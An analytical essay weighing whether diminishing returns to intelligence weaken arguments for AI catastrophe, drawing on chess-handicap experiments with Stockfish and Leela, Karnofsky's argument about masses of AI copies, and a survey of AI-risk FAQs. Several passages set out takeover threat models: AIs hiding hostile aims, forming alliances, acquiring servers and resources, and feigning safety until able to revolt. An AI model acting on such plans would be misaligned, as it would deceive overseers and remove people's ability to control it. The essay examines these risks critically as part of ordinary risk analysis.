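Even a small lead can be decisive if the contest repeats. A side that wins 55% of independent contests has about an 82% chance of winning most of 100 and a 99.9% chance of winning most of 1,000. *AI as the slightly unbeatable opponent*, a forum essay, argues that an AI could take control just by making slightly better decisions more consistently than people, and some proponent FAQs also claim that small advantages compound. The essay's main example, however, involves an enormous lead. Its author estimates that every 1,500 rating points in the video game Dota 2 triple a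 player's odds of winning, so a top player 12,000 points above the average has 6,561 to 1 odds of beating an average player.

People who lose the first ten rounds of a real conflict might also change tactics, unite or cut the power before the thousandth round. But repeated attempts at a takeover are dangerous if one defeat would be permanent. If people had a 97% chance of stopping each attempt, and the attempts were independent, they would have only about a 50% chance of stopping 23 in a row.

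### Starting with fewer pieces

A sceptic can answer that a new AI would start at a disadvantage because humanity already has armies, factories and power stations. titotal's *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* uses chess to test how much such a head start is worth.

By titotal's own estimate, the match was between an amateur rated about 1,100 and the program Stockfish 14, rated about 3,549. The Elo formula gives the amateur about one chance in 1.3 million in a game with equal pieces. In the experiment, Stockfish started with pieces missing and played at the strongest setting on the chess website Lichess, with about a second to think. Players conventionally count a queen as 9 points, a rook as 5, a bishop or knight as 3 and a pawn as 1, so a full set is worth 39.

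| Pieces removed from Stockfish | Points, titotal against Stockfish | Result for titotal |
|---|---|---|
| Queen | 39 against 30 | Lost only 1 game in 10 |
| Two bishops | 39 against 33 | 2 wins and 2 losses |
| Rook | 39 against 34 | First win after about 50 games |
| Knight | 39 against 36 | Lost every game |

The winning method was to avoid bad mistakes and swap pieces whenever possible. With an extra queen, titotal began with 30% more material than Stockfish. Once both sides had lost their bishops and knights, the advantage grew to 50% (27 points to 18), and Stockfish had fewer pieces left to set traps with.

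The rook helped much less than the two bishops, although it was worth only one point less. Rooks start in the corner and usually matter late in the game, and by then Stockfish had won back most of the missing material. The resources humans hold could also come into play too late. For example, a government's ability to shut down data centres would help little if officials couldn't agree to use it until an AI had spread elsewhere.

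titotal concludes that some disadvantages are too large for any level of intelligence to overcome, and that people with a weaker AI they can control might defeat a stronger one they can't. The essay acknowledges that the results give very little idea of how large the disadvantage would have to be outside chess.

They were a poor guide even within chess. Stockfish looks for the best move against an opponent who makes no mistakes. That works well from an equal position, but a player who is down a queen can win only if the opponent makes a mistake, and so should keep the position complicated and avoid trades. Several readers made this criticism in the comments on *When do brains beat brawn in chess*, the LessWrong version of the essay, and suggested training a program to exploit human mistakes.

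#### Programs trained to play from behind

Volunteers who work on Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program, have since built versions of it for handicap games. Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning lc0 network for odds games* (2024) describes an unofficial match in which a version trained to play without a knight beat the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman 15–3. Komodo Dragon, an older program that also played without a knight, had won 3 games, drawn 8 and lost 10 against grandmasters. Leela had also lost to the grandmaster David Navara before this training, according to VnExpress' *Siêu máy chấp mã, thua Đại kiện tướng cờ vua*.

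The world's second-ranked player, Hikaru Nakamura, did no better than Lenderman in fast games. The Spectator's *Man and machine* (2025) reports that he lost 14–2 despite having an extra knight. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who helps to run the programs, writes in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that Nakamura also lost with an extra rook. The table shows how the results changed with the handicap and the time available.

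| Leela plays without | Starting time | Opponent | Leela's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A knight (before special training) | Rapid and blitz | David Navara | Lost 7–3 |
| A knight | 15 minutes | Aleksandr Lenderman | Won 15–3 |
| A knight | 60 minutes | Joel Benjamin | Lost 4.5–3.5 |
| A knight | Blitz | Hikaru Nakamura | Won 14–2 |
| A rook | 3 minutes | Hikaru Nakamura | Won 9.5–4.5 |
| A rook | 90 minutes | 17 players with an average rating of 2,166 | Won 22–9 |

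The last match took place in November 2025. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports that nobody won a game with a rook's head start without playing at least 97% accurately by Stockfish's measure, and some people lost with 92%.

In March 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player to make a winning score against a version of Leela that started without its queen, while the human was missing only a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes more than 400 games by international masters, grandmasters and one other strong player, with three minutes each plus one second per move. Only Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's best blitz players, came out ahead, with a score of 20–14. In 2025 Kaufman estimated that a player would need a Lichess blitz rating of about 2,550 to break even with a whole extra queen, and titotal's rating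 was 1,200.

A reviewer of the LessWrong version, *When do brains beat brawn in chess*, wrote that the new programs severely undermine the essay's main result. They do undermine its estimate of how large a head start is enough, but not its general claim, because Leela would still lose to almost anyone if it had only a king.

Much of the improvement came from better preparation for this kind of game. *Search-contempt* (2025) reports that when Leela played without a queen, a new way of choosing which moves to examine raised its winning percentage from 35% to 58% with a similar amount of computing. An AI trained for office work might likewise be bad at fighting from a weak position, as Stockfish was, and improve a great deal with practice. Estimates of what a superintelligence could do may therefore be much too low if they are based on today's systems.

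The results are more encouraging when people have more time. Kaufman estimates that players with a rook's head start did about 600 rating points better in 90-minute games than in three-minute ones. Leela moved quickly in both, so its opponents got most of the benefit of the extra time. People might also do better in a slower conflict, if they noticed it and used the time to think.

The organizers also refuse the prize to anyone they suspect of using a computer. With an extra queen and the help of an ordinary chess program, an amateur could presumably beat Leela easily. This supports titotal's point about weaker AI that people can control, as long as that AI stays on people's side.

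#### Why a real conflict would differ

The real world has secrets, new technology and betrayal, which titotal expects to favour the more intelligent side. A chess program also has to wait for its opponent's move, whereas a fast AI could act many times while people were still deciding. One LessWrong reader compares people's handling of the real world to a four-year-old's third game of chess, which would leave machines enormous room to do better. That comparison is a guess, but nobody has good evidence that people are close to perfect play in politics or war.

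Another reader argues that a smart AI with few resources wouldn't start an open fight. It would make alliances, hide and gather strength, as an intelligent person would in its place. This seriously weakens any comparison with chess, where both sides know from the first move that they are opponents. But an AI that hides by avoiding every suspicious action also gives up many quick ways to gain power.

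Humans could also have a far greater advantage over a rogue AI than an extra queen gives a chess player. Armies could attack the AI's servers while it still depended on people for electricity, and titotal remarks that it's hard to stop a missile with intelligence alone.

### Numbers in place of brilliance

AI might not need brilliance to overcome a shortage of resources if people built it in huge numbers. Holden Karnofsky, who helped lead Open Philanthropy, made this argument in 2022 in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog, Cold Takes. He thinks superintelligence would be dangerous, but he sets it aside and assumes AI that can do roughly what a remote worker can do.

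Training an AI takes far more computing than running it, and Karnofsky's calculation relies on this difference. He assumes that training takes 10³⁰ basic calculations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ a second. The computing used for training could then run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, which is about 300 million years, or 300 million copies for a year each. That is more than 100 times the number of people in the American armed forces, including reserves, and about 6% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more computers and research how to run more copies on the same computers, so he expects their numbers could soon reach billions.

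These figures are assumptions for illustration, and the answer depends heavily on them. If running a copy took 100 times as much computing, the same resources would support three million copies instead of 300 million. Three million skilled workers would be very valuable to one company, but they could not overpower humanity by numbers alone.

Karnofsky also assumes, for the sake of argument, that the AIs want to overthrow people and work together to do it. He asks readers to imagine a huge and growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet who are trying to bring down civilization over the internet. If that would be frightening, he reasons, an equally large population of AIs should be too. The comparison holds only if the AIs are united. Companies and governments with rival systems might keep one another in check, but Karnofsky answers that this wouldn't protect people if the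 AIs sided with each other.

#### What the argument avoids

The argument doesn't depend on any returns to intelligence above the human level. A person can accept all of it while believing that no mind could be smarter than Einstein's, or that being smarter would bring almost no benefit. Chaos isn't much of an obstacle either, since people already carry out large plans in spite of it.

But adding more copies also has diminishing returns. Three hundred million copies have to wait as long for a cell culture to grow as three do. Copies of one model may also share its blind spots, so a million of them could check a plan and all miss the same mistake. Even if the copies together could think as much as humanity does, they would start with far fewer factories, vehicles and weapons.

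Physical resources and trust are therefore the more serious obstacles. The AIs would run on machines that people own and could switch off. Karnofsky replies that they could persuade or pay people to help them, obtain servers and property of their own, and hide what they were doing until they were strong enough to resist. He admits that the details are speculative. Human criminals and rebels have done each of these things on a smaller scale, but that doesn't show that AIs could do them all at once without the authorities noticing.

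His better answer is that people would probably hand over much of what the AIs needed. If AI is profitable, companies will use it in management, factories and robots, and armies may let it operate drones. The AIs wouldn't need to be clever to gain authority that people had already given them for ordinary commercial reasons. The speed of adoption therefore matters more to the argument than intelligence does. If hospitals, courts and armies take 30 years to rely on AI, a hostile population of copies will control much less for most of that time.

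### Which arguments need steep returns?

Diminishing returns damage some accounts of AI catastrophe badly and leave others almost untouched.

| How AI causes a catastrophe | What the account depends on | Does it need steep returns to intelligence? |
|---|---|---|
| One system invents a decisive technology within days | Thinking replaces nearly all experiments | Yes |
| One system with few resources outwits everyone | Intelligence makes up for a very weak start | Yes |
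| One system improves itself until no rival can stop it | Self-improvement is fast, and the extra intelligence brings power | Yes, unless a small lead is enough |
| A system finds one extremely destructive idea | The idea is within reach, and defence against it is hard | No, if the idea takes little more than human ability |
| Huge numbers of human-level copies overpower people | The copies are cheap, united and able to get physical resources | No |
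| People gradually lose control through economic competition | AI is cheaper or somewhat better, and rivals punish anyone who keeps people in charge | No |

The first three accounts are also the ones in which a single machine surprises the world. Anyone convinced by the diminishing-returns objection should give them much less weight. The other three have demanding conditions too, but these concern cost, cooperation between AIs and people's choices, which the objection doesn't address.

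Carlsmith multiplies the probabilities of his six premises to estimate the total risk, which he originally put at about 5%. Halving the probability of premise 5, that the damage grows until humanity permanently loses power, would therefore halve the total to about 2.5%. To remove the risk, diminishing returns would have to make that premise nearly impossible, which is hard to justify because some accounts of catastrophe need only human-level ability. The effect on the other premises is less clear. For example, if extra intelligence brought little profit, companies would have less reason to build the most capable systems.

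### What a slower danger would look like

If each generation of AI were only slightly more powerful than the last, one system's failures would be a better guide to how the next might fail. A company that caught this year's model stealing money or disobeying an order would probably have time to investigate before it built a much more powerful one. Self-improvement might still increase intelligence rapidly, but the danger would increase more slowly.

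If returns shrink, weaker AI could also better protect people from stronger AI. On the I/(I+1) curve from the first section, a system with 10 units of intelligence has almost as much power as one with 100. Several trusted weaker systems would have a good chance of containing a stronger one. An unaided person with 1 unit would be in a worse position, so the protection depends on trustworthy AI as well as on the shape of the curve.

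More warning wouldn't guarantee a response. Karnofsky expects people to catch some AIs misbehaving early on, but he doubts that this would lead the world to stop using AIs. He compares the danger to a revolution, in which people mostly avoid attacking the government while it's hopeless, then rise up together when they see a chance of winning. AIs that did the same would look safe while they grew stronger. But they would have to share a hostile aim and conceal it for years, which becomes harder the longer people have to test them.

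Gradual loss of control requires no hidden plan, and it could happen without brilliant machines if automated firms kept a lasting advantage. Suppose that automated firms of the kind Patel expects begin with 1% of the economy and their output grows by 20% a year relative to everyone else's. They would account for half of the economy after about 25 years, or after about 94 years if the advantage were 5% a year.

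AI systems could make up a large share of the economy without controlling it. People could own the automated firms, tax them and set the laws they operate under, much as shareholders and governments now control companies whose work they don't understand. The danger is that competition would gradually weaken these powers. A firm that waited for its directors to approve each decision would lose business to one that didn't, and an army might face the same pressure from a faster rival. Each reduction in oversight could be reasonable for whoever made it, but after a few decades people might be unable to run their power grids or armies without the systems they wanted to restrain.

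## Which version of the objection did the AI risk FAQs answer?

Someone who considers AI dangerous can accept that returns to intelligence diminish and still warn about cheap copies of AI or a gradual loss of control. Few proponents' FAQs make this argument. The most common argument in a sample of nine pages is that intelligence has no limit near the human level. Three of the pages also answer the argument about slow experiments, but none of the three estimates the total delay. Hardly any of the nine discuss chaos or institutions.

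### The sample

The nine pages come from five sources, all written by people who think the risk is serious:

- lukeprog (2011), in *Criticisms of intelligence explosion*, collected objections, many of them from well-known sceptics, and answered most in a few sentences. He posted the list on LessWrong on 22 November 2011. The username belongs to Luke Muehlhauser, who led MIRI for several years.
- Scott Alexander wrote *Superintelligence FAQ* in 2016 for readers new to the subject. Its headings are questions that a doubtful newcomer might ask.
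- MIRI's *The problem* (2025) is an essay rather than a list of questions, but MIRI wrote it as an introduction to the risk of extinction.
- Two pages are from the online FAQ for Yudkowsky and Soares's book: the one on experiments discussed earlier, and If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *How smart could a superintelligence get?*
- Four are from AISafety.info: its page on experiments, *Human-level is not the limit*, *How powerful would a superintelligence become?* and *What could a superintelligent AI do*.

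All these pages discuss how intelligent a machine could become or what it could do with its intelligence. An introduction that ignored the subject wouldn't qualify, so the sample favours FAQs that deal with it. AISafety.info alone has more than 300 articles, and the sample doesn't cover the lists of objections from the campaign group PauseAI, 80,000 Hours or the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The sample can show which answers FAQ writers have given, but not how common each answer is.

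In the table, "returns" means the diminishing-returns objection and "reinvestment" means the claim that self-improvement would slow down. The last row covers a list of counterarguments by Katja Grace, who works on AI risk but argues for the objection instead of answering it.

| Page | Quotes a sceptic? | Claim addressed | Kind of reply | Numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Criticisms of intelligence explosion*: hard limits | Yes | Ceiling | Concedes a limit, but places it far away | None |
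| The same list: learning from experience | Yes | Reinvestment | Redefinition, then an argument from numbers | "Billions" of learners |
| The same list: manipulating objects | Yes | Returns | Substitute: robots are improving too | None |
| The same list: no small set of insights | Yes, Hanson | Reinvestment | Denial | "Dozens or thousands" of improvements |
| *Superintelligence FAQ* | No, but imagines one | Reinvestment and returns | Denial, with examples | Speed of thought and discovery |
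| MIRI | No | Ceiling and returns | Denial of a ceiling, concession on experiments | Speed of thought and discovery |
| If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: how smart | No | Ceiling and returns | Denial | Speed of thought |
| If Anyone Builds It: experiments | No | Returns | Concession, with ways to save time | Examples, but no total |
| *Wouldn't a superintelligence be slowed down* | No | Returns | Concession, with ways to save time | Speed of thought |
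| *Human-level is not the limit* | Paraphrases one | Ceiling and returns | Denial, then redefinition | Speed and number of minds |
| *How powerful would a superintelligence become?* | No | Ceiling and returns | Concedes that power also depends on resources | Speed and number of minds |
| *What could a superintelligent AI do* | No | Ceiling on tasks | Denial, except for physical laws | None |
| Grace | Argues for the objection herself | Returns, reinvestment and ceilings on tasks | None | Some, for people |

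Nearly all the numbers in the FAQs describe how fast machines could think or how many there could be. Only Alexander and MIRI estimate how much faster science would advance, and both do so by assuming that discovery speeds up as much as thinking does.

### Arguments against a ceiling

Under the heading of hard limits, lukeprog quotes Jeff Hawkins, who designed the PalmPilot handheld computer. Hawkins compares an intelligence explosion to computers that design faster computers. He says such computers might speed up progress for a while, but exponential growth would need more and more matter, energy and time. In *Criticisms of intelligence explosion*, lukeprog answers that physical limits "easily allow the intelligence required to transform the solar system".

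This is a good reply to anyone who thinks physics stops intelligence at the human level, but it leaves open when progress would start to slow. It also depends on the assumption that some achievable level of intelligence would be enough to transform the solar system, which someone who believes in sharply diminishing returns might deny. A reader asked lukeprog how he knew it would be enough, since nanotechnology might have its own hard limits.

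The first of MIRI's five main points is that there is no ceiling at the human level. Its evidence includes Go, where AI took about a year to go from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the best. Alexander counts eighteen years to beating everyone, because he starts in 1997, when the best Go program beat an 11-year-old who had given it an 11-stone head start. According to Grace, chess programs reached amateur level in the 1950s but didn't beat the world champion until 1997. These histories are all evidence against a ceiling at the human level, but they don't show that machines always pass through the human range quickly.

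MIRI, Alexander and AISafety.info all mention the birth canal. A baby's head has to fit through it, which limits the size of human brains but not of computers. This is a good argument that larger minds are possible, but a weaker one that they would be much more useful, because natural selection stops enlarging a brain when the disadvantages of extra tissue outweigh its benefits.

*Why do people think intelligence will be easy*, a question on LessWrong, asks why people are confident that returns to intelligence start to diminish sharply only far above the most intelligent humans. If human brains stopped growing because larger heads made birth too dangerous, extra intelligence might still have been very valuable. But if they stopped because a cleverer hunter-gatherer found hardly any more food, removing the limit on head size would gain much less. The FAQs don't give evidence for choosing between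 these explanations. Even if the second is correct, intelligence that doesn't help with finding food could still be useful for designing weapons.

Yudkowsky and Soares's answer to the question of how smart a superintelligence could get begins "Very smart." A footnote gives their calculation, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, that a computer could think 10,000 times faster than a person even if it needed 1,000 transistor switches in a row to reproduce one nerve impulse. They refer readers to Chapter 6 of the book for the argument that such intelligence would bring real-world power.

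### Learning and experiments

Hawkins also told an interviewer that intelligence comes largely from experience, so machines would need time to train in each field. The first of lukeprog's two replies in *Criticisms of intelligence explosion* is that intelligence, defined as "optimization power", doesn't necessarily need experience of the outside world. This removes Hawkins's objection mostly by changing what "intelligence" means.

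The second reply is better. A machine spread across the internet could learn through billions of sub-agents at once and share the lessons almost instantly. This would speed up any learning that agents can do in parallel, but not a long series of experiments that each depend on the one before.

lukeprog's shortest reply to a related objection is to Gordon Moore, the co-founder of Intel, who doubted that machines would match people's ability to manipulate objects. lukeprog answers in one sentence that robotics is making strong progress. That is a reason to expect the obstacle to shrink, but it leaves open how much an AI could do in the meantime.

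#### Einstein at 200 times the speed

Alexander's most detailed argument in *Superintelligence FAQ* is about speed. He compares the computer that ran AlphaGo with a Chinese supercomputer 200 times as fast. An AI as intelligent as Einstein might make a revolutionary discovery every five years on the first computer and about every nine days on the second. A computer 100 times as fast as the second would cut this to about two hours.

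Alexander writes "Or something" after the last figure, so he evidently doesn't intend it to be precise. But the calculation works only if discovery consists entirely of thinking, which is closer to the truth for Einstein's theories than for biology.

He then supposes that the AI does AI research. It starts with 40 breakthroughs a year, and each one makes it about 10% faster. The first takes nine days, but by the end of March it is making a breakthrough every second. In this calculation, every breakthrough helps as much as the last. If each gain were half the one before, as in Chalmers's example, the AI would never become more than about 21% faster than when it started. Alexander says that the explosion is possible, but that nobody can be sure it would happen. He also says that the cycle would stop at a technical obstacle that even a mind far beyond Einstein's couldn't get around, but he doesn't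 consider whether it might slow down long before that.

#### Two hundred years of progress a week

MIRI asks readers to imagine a small nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times as fast as people. It says they would make another 200 years of scientific progress every week. That figure is 10,000 weeks converted into years, so it measures thinking time. In the next paragraph, MIRI concedes that such a civilization wouldn't necessarily develop technology 10,000 times faster. It uses the same comparison with grocery shopping as the book's FAQ.

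The concession could greatly reduce the estimate. If just 1% of research time is waiting that nobody can shorten, Amdahl's law gives a speedup of about 99 times, so a week would bring just under two years of progress instead of 200. To reach even half of MIRI's figure, the scientists could spend no more than about 53 minutes on such waiting for each year of work at the original speed.

MIRI replies that good thinkers can get by with less testing. Programmers at Google try several designs a day because their tests are cheap, while engineers building a space probe plan carefully and run simulations because their tests are expensive. A very fast mind would find every test slow, so it would plan every project as carefully as engineers plan a space probe. MIRI also expects such a mind to prefer very small machines or engineered microbes, which could run experiments much faster than human-scale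 equipment.

The comparison supports the claim that planning can replace some tests, but engineers still spend years building and testing space probes. MIRI may well be right to conclude that progress would still be extraordinarily fast by human standards, but it doesn't adjust the 200-year figure to allow for waiting.

### From intelligence to power

Alexander's *Superintelligence FAQ* comes closest to stating the objection as a sceptic would. Alexander imagines someone saying that even an AI far smarter than Einstein is still just one program in a supercomputer. His first answer is that intelligence is the only advantage humans have over lions, and we control lions completely. He then raises a problem with his own comparison, which is that lions would tear apart a single human who had no materials for making tools.

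He replies that a superintelligence, unlike that human, would have all of civilization to use. This is a real answer to the diminishing-returns objection, because it gives readers who already believe in extremely intelligent machines a reason to think one could gain power. The machine could persuade people and break into computers instead of starting from nothing.

Alexander's evidence is weaker. He calls Hitler a lower bound on how much harm superintelligent persuaders could do. His lower bound for programmers is Satoshi Nakamoto, who became a multibillionaire after posting the design for Bitcoin on an internet forum. Both cases show that a person can turn words or code into great wealth or power. But most gifted speakers never take over a country, and most clever designs posted online make nobody rich. Hitler also needed a party, an army and years of political crisis. When an outcome depends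 on so much outside the individual, someone more skilled can't expect to do at least as well.

#### Conquistadors and compounding

Yudkowsky and Soares address power more briefly in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies. They write that groups of people, such as the Spanish conquistadors, have repeatedly used fairly small advantages in science, technology and planning to dominate others whose brains were essentially the same as theirs.

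The Spanish conquests are better evidence about technology than about intelligence. The Spanish also had Indigenous allies, and smallpox killed a large share of their opponents. The conquests show that a small force can bring down a much larger society under the right conditions, which is worrying if an AI could find similar allies, but they don't show how often greater intelligence alone would produce those conditions.

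Yudkowsky and Soares also claim on the same page that even small advantages can "compound extremely quickly". Suppose an AI's resources grow 5% more than everyone else's in each round of competition. After 50 rounds, the ratio of its resources to theirs is about 11 times what it was at the start. But if the 5% edge shrinks by a tenth each round, to 4.5%, then 4.05% and so on, that ratio never rises by more than about 64%. The AI's eventual lead therefore depends on how fast its advantage shrinks, which is what people who believe in diminishing returns are arguing about. Yudkowsky and Soares give no reason to expect one pattern over the other, though they add that AI's actual advantages look far from small.

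#### Determination, courage and money

AISafety.info addresses people who think human success depends mainly on something other than intelligence, "perhaps determination or courage". *Human-level is not the limit* replies that the processes that make AI more intelligent can also improve its determination, courage and any other mental trait that matters. The book FAQ similarly answers people who think intelligence is overrated by counting charisma as part of intelligence.

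AISafety.info's reply works against a sceptic who says that AI will lack drive. But Patel's objection was about legal authority and other people's trust, and courage wouldn't give a machine legal powers such as a vote. The reply's two examples are both mental traits, so it answers a version of the objection that is much easier to deal with.

AISafety.info does better in *How powerful would a superintelligence become?*, which treats power as the result of cognitive ability, technology and resources. According to the page, nobody can say what resources a superintelligence would control, because that depends on how people interact with it. An AI in a box might have none, while one that ran a fully automated economy could have nearly all of them. This separates intelligence from power more clearly than any other FAQ page in the sample, but the page gives no argument for how a boxed AI would come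 to run the economy if people didn't want it to.

*What could a superintelligent AI do* gives a much simpler answer. It states that a superintelligent AI could do anything we can imagine humanity doing, and that the only hard limit is the laws of physics. This may be true of what could eventually happen, but it leaves out the time, resources and permission humanity would need to do the same things.

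### Chaos, hard problems and institutions

Chaos doesn't appear as a limit in lukeprog's list, Alexander's FAQ, MIRI's essay, the book's page on how smart AI could get or any of AISafety.info's four pages. MIRI comes closest when it writes that the world is large and surprising, so an agent with long-term aims has to notice obstacles and adapt when its plans fail. This is a short version of the argument that an AI can correct its course instead of predicting everything in advance, but MIRI uses it to explain why AI will pursue goals, not to answer doubts about AI's power.

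AISafety.info mentions a different limit on prediction and planning. According to *How powerful would a superintelligence become?*, a superintelligence couldn't solve "NP-hard" problems in polynomial time. These are problems, such as finding the shortest route through many cities, for which every known exact method can take explosively longer as the problem grows. (Mathematicians haven't proved that no faster method exists.)

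This is one of the clearest cases of diminishing returns in any of the FAQs, although AISafety.info doesn't develop it. Suppose someone has to find the best combination of yes-or-no choices and can do no better than try them all. Each extra choice doubles the work. The same page describes a billion geniuses thinking a million times faster than people. Together they would do a million billion times as much thinking as one genius, but they could handle only about 50 more choices. In practice the limit often matters less, because a good answer may be nearly as useful as the best one. Delivery companies, for example, plan efficient routes without proving that they are the shortest.

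Alexander returned to physical limits much later, in an essay on the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2025). He describes "sober thinkers" who object that an AI can't do physically impossible things, however smart it is. He then gives the reply that things may look impossible only because the observer is too stupid to see how to do them. A chimpanzee in a tree might feel safe from humans because it couldn't foresee ladders, chainsaws or helicopters. This is a good reason to distrust a long list of things AI will supposedly never do. But the same reply would apply to a perpetual motion machine, so we can't use it to work out which apparent limits are real.

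The FAQs mostly discuss institutions as things that people might use against AI. In *Superintelligence FAQ*, Alexander says that slow progress would give people time to build institutions that promote cooperation. MIRI discusses governments at length because it wants them to halt the development of superintelligence. Neither considers how far an AI's plans would depend on courts, banks or officials who could refuse to deal with it. MIRI does observe that shutting AI down will become harder as the economy relies on it more, which is a good reason to expect some of the protection that such refusals offer to weaken over time.

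### What readers told lukeprog

The 2011 list is the best test of whether a FAQ writer overlooked diminishing returns, because a reader pointed them out to lukeprog at the time. The reader commented on *Criticisms of intelligence explosion* that "harsh diminishing returns" to intelligence amplification were the most important criticism of the argument for an explosion.

The comment defines f(x, y) as the difficulty of designing a mind of intelligence y for a designer of intelligence x. Difficulty could mean the expected time to complete the design. An explosion requires f(x, x + 1), the time to design a mind one step smarter than the designer, to fall fairly quickly as x rises. People often argue for this by pointing out that smarter designers are better at designing minds, but that shows only that f falls when y stays the same. For example, suppose

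f(x, y) = e^(y² − x²)

Under this formula, a smarter designer always designs any given mind faster. But designers with 1, 2 and 3 units of intelligence take about 20, 148 and 1,097 units of time to design a mind one step smarter than themselves. Each step takes about seven times as long as the last. The time needed to design a mind one step less intelligent falls from 0.37 to 0.05 and then 0.007.

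The reader applied this to an argument by Chalmers, who had noted that raising a person's intelligence from average to Alan Turing's level also raises their ability to design machines, from almost nothing to a basic computer. In this example, the designer makes a machine less intelligent than himself. The formula is invented, so it isn't evidence that an intelligence explosion would stall, but it shows a gap in a common argument for one.

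lukeprog's list has no entry for this criticism. He did add another reader's complaint, that the case for an explosion had too much theory and too little evidence. He also agreed with a reader called XiXiDu that the criticisms collected so far were weaker than XiXiDu's own. XiXiDu had linked to *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk*, which accuses people worried about AI of treating intelligence as a "cornucopia" that can produce endless novelty.

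The entry closest to this objection quotes Hanson's doubts that a small set of insights could make a mind better at everything. lukeprog replies that an intelligence explosion doesn't need one breakthrough that improves every ability, because an AI could use its speed and its ability to copy itself to make dozens or thousands of separate improvements. This is a sensible answer to Hanson, but it assumes that the thousandth improvement isn't too much harder to find than the first.

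lukeprog had marked the page "under construction", and the missing entry concerns how hard it is to design smarter minds, not how much power they would have. It still shows that somebody raised diminishing returns clearly and early. Other readers thought the format was part of the problem. One objected that because every criticism came with its reply, lukeprog seemed to be choosing criticisms he could answer easily. That reader suggested writing the strongest possible attack first and collecting the responses elsewhere.

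### Grace's list of counterarguments

Grace did something similar in 2022, comparing Alice, a Stone Age genius, with Bob, a person of average ability living in the United States today. Fetching water could take Alice a whole day, while Bob can order drinks from overseas. Bob's power comes from knowledge and organization that other people built up, so Grace argues that we shouldn't expect a machine slightly smarter than one person to outdo a whole society.

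Grace's main example is the Manhattan Project, which took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann among them. An AI somewhat smarter than von Neumann might save a lot of effort on a similar project, but it wouldn't replace the other hundred thousand people. This is a strong argument against the risk from a single genius AI, but a much weaker one against the risk from a large population of copies. Grace accepts that AI systems with as much combined ability as a million human civilizations could probably take over.

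Grace also asks how much room for improvement different tasks have. She thinks forks are already about 95% as good as they can be, so no designer could make one twice as useful. Competitive tasks have more room, because a better player can keep winning however good the opponent already is. But if everyone has AI, the prosecution and the defence will both have brilliant AI lawyers, and trial results may stay much the same.

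She describes what the world might look like if headroom is small. Science has a brief golden age and then slows down again. Progress is very fast only in fields where thinking had been the main bottleneck, and medicine is not one of them. People remain hard to predict and manipulate. Here she states the diminishing-returns objection without softening it, although she takes AI risk seriously.

Some of her evidence for it is poor. She reports that people with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average intelligence, and remarks that Mensa, a club for people with high IQs, isn't a major force in the world. Neither fact is much evidence about machines far outside the human range. One reader also replied that AI wouldn't need much headroom to be disruptive, since a slightly better business or military tactic might be enough to defeat a rival.

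Grace concludes that AI catastrophe is a reasonable concern, but she doesn't see how anyone could think it overwhelmingly likely. Her list disproves the claim that people worried about AI never considered diminishing returns. It is weaker evidence about the FAQs, because she wrote it to find gaps in the case for catastrophe, and a newcomer who reads only the FAQs might never see it.

### In defence of the FAQ writers

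FAQ writers can reasonably say that they answer the questions people ask. For instance, lukeprog didn't invent the claim about hard limits, since Hawkins had made it in public. Sceptics also mix the claims. Kelly listed a ceiling and diminishing returns together in 2017, and a commenter complained that Heninger and Johnson had combined the question of whether AI could far exceed people with whether it could know everything. Many newcomers have more basic questions than either, such as whether serious scientists worry about AI at all. PauseAI's *The extinction risk of superintelligent AI* addresses this by quoting Stephen Hawking and Geoffrey Hinton.

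This explains why FAQs give so much space to the ceiling objection, but it doesn't fully excuse the rest. Kelly had published his argument about slow experiments in 2008, three years before lukeprog's list, and it isn't especially technical. Many people without training in AI would ask how a clever computer could make a drug without testing it.

Two longer replies deal with magnitudes more seriously than the FAQs do. Sotala first wrote *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* in September 2016, the same year as Alexander's FAQ, and Yudkowsky answered Chollet in 2017. A FAQ can leave such details to a longer work if it tells readers where to look, as the page on how smart AI could get does by pointing to Chapter 6. But when MIRI prints its figure of 200 years a week, the discount for experiments has to appear with it, because the number is what many readers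 will remember.

The strongest defence is that the case for catastrophe doesn't depend on steep returns. MIRI calls its nation of fast human-level scientists a "minimum floor" on what superintelligence could do, and AISafety.info describes a "hive" of thousands or millions of supergeniuses. Both resemble Karnofsky's argument that huge numbers of human-level copies could be enough. A LessWrong user commenting on *Criticisms of intelligence explosion* argued more broadly that if humanity permanently loses control of the future, it doesn't matter whether the cause is an intelligence explosion or something slower.

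These arguments make returns above the human level less important but bottlenecks more important. A nation of human-level scientists would still have to wait for experiments and ask for permission, because it has no new abilities that would let it avoid either. An author who relies on sheer numbers should therefore spend more time on laboratories, factories and institutions, and the FAQs don't do this.

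### Missing, weakened or underweighted?

The FAQs as a whole addressed at least part of the diminishing-returns objection, but they left out chaos almost completely. That is probably the least important omission, because an AI that can correct its plans doesn't need to predict a chaotic system far ahead. Their neglect of institutions is more serious, because an AI might need years to gain money, legal authority or trusted positions, and those years could be when people have the best chance of stopping it.

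The replies to Moore and to people who credit success to determination weakened the objection. Each addressed an obstacle that better engineering could remove, such as clumsy robots or a lack of courage, and did not address the harder ones. There is no evidence that lukeprog or AISafety.info did this deliberately, and the short format makes it easy to do by accident.

The FAQs gave a real answer about experiments but too little weight to their own concession. The two pages on the subject explain how an AI might spend less time waiting for experiments, and MIRI accepts that testing is a bottleneck. But MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of human extinction above 90% without an aggressive policy response soon. That leaves less than 10% for all the ways the argument could fail combined, including bottlenecks giving people several years to react.

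One reader of the LessWrong version of *The problem* thought this kind of delay would make a takeover about three times less likely if it gave people three years to work with AI of roughly human ability before it became obviously superintelligent. That is only a guess, and a longer wait would help little if AI companies used it to build more capable systems instead of safer ones. But if the reader is right, a 90% risk would fall to 30%, so the length of the delay needs a fuller answer than a comparison with grocery shopping.
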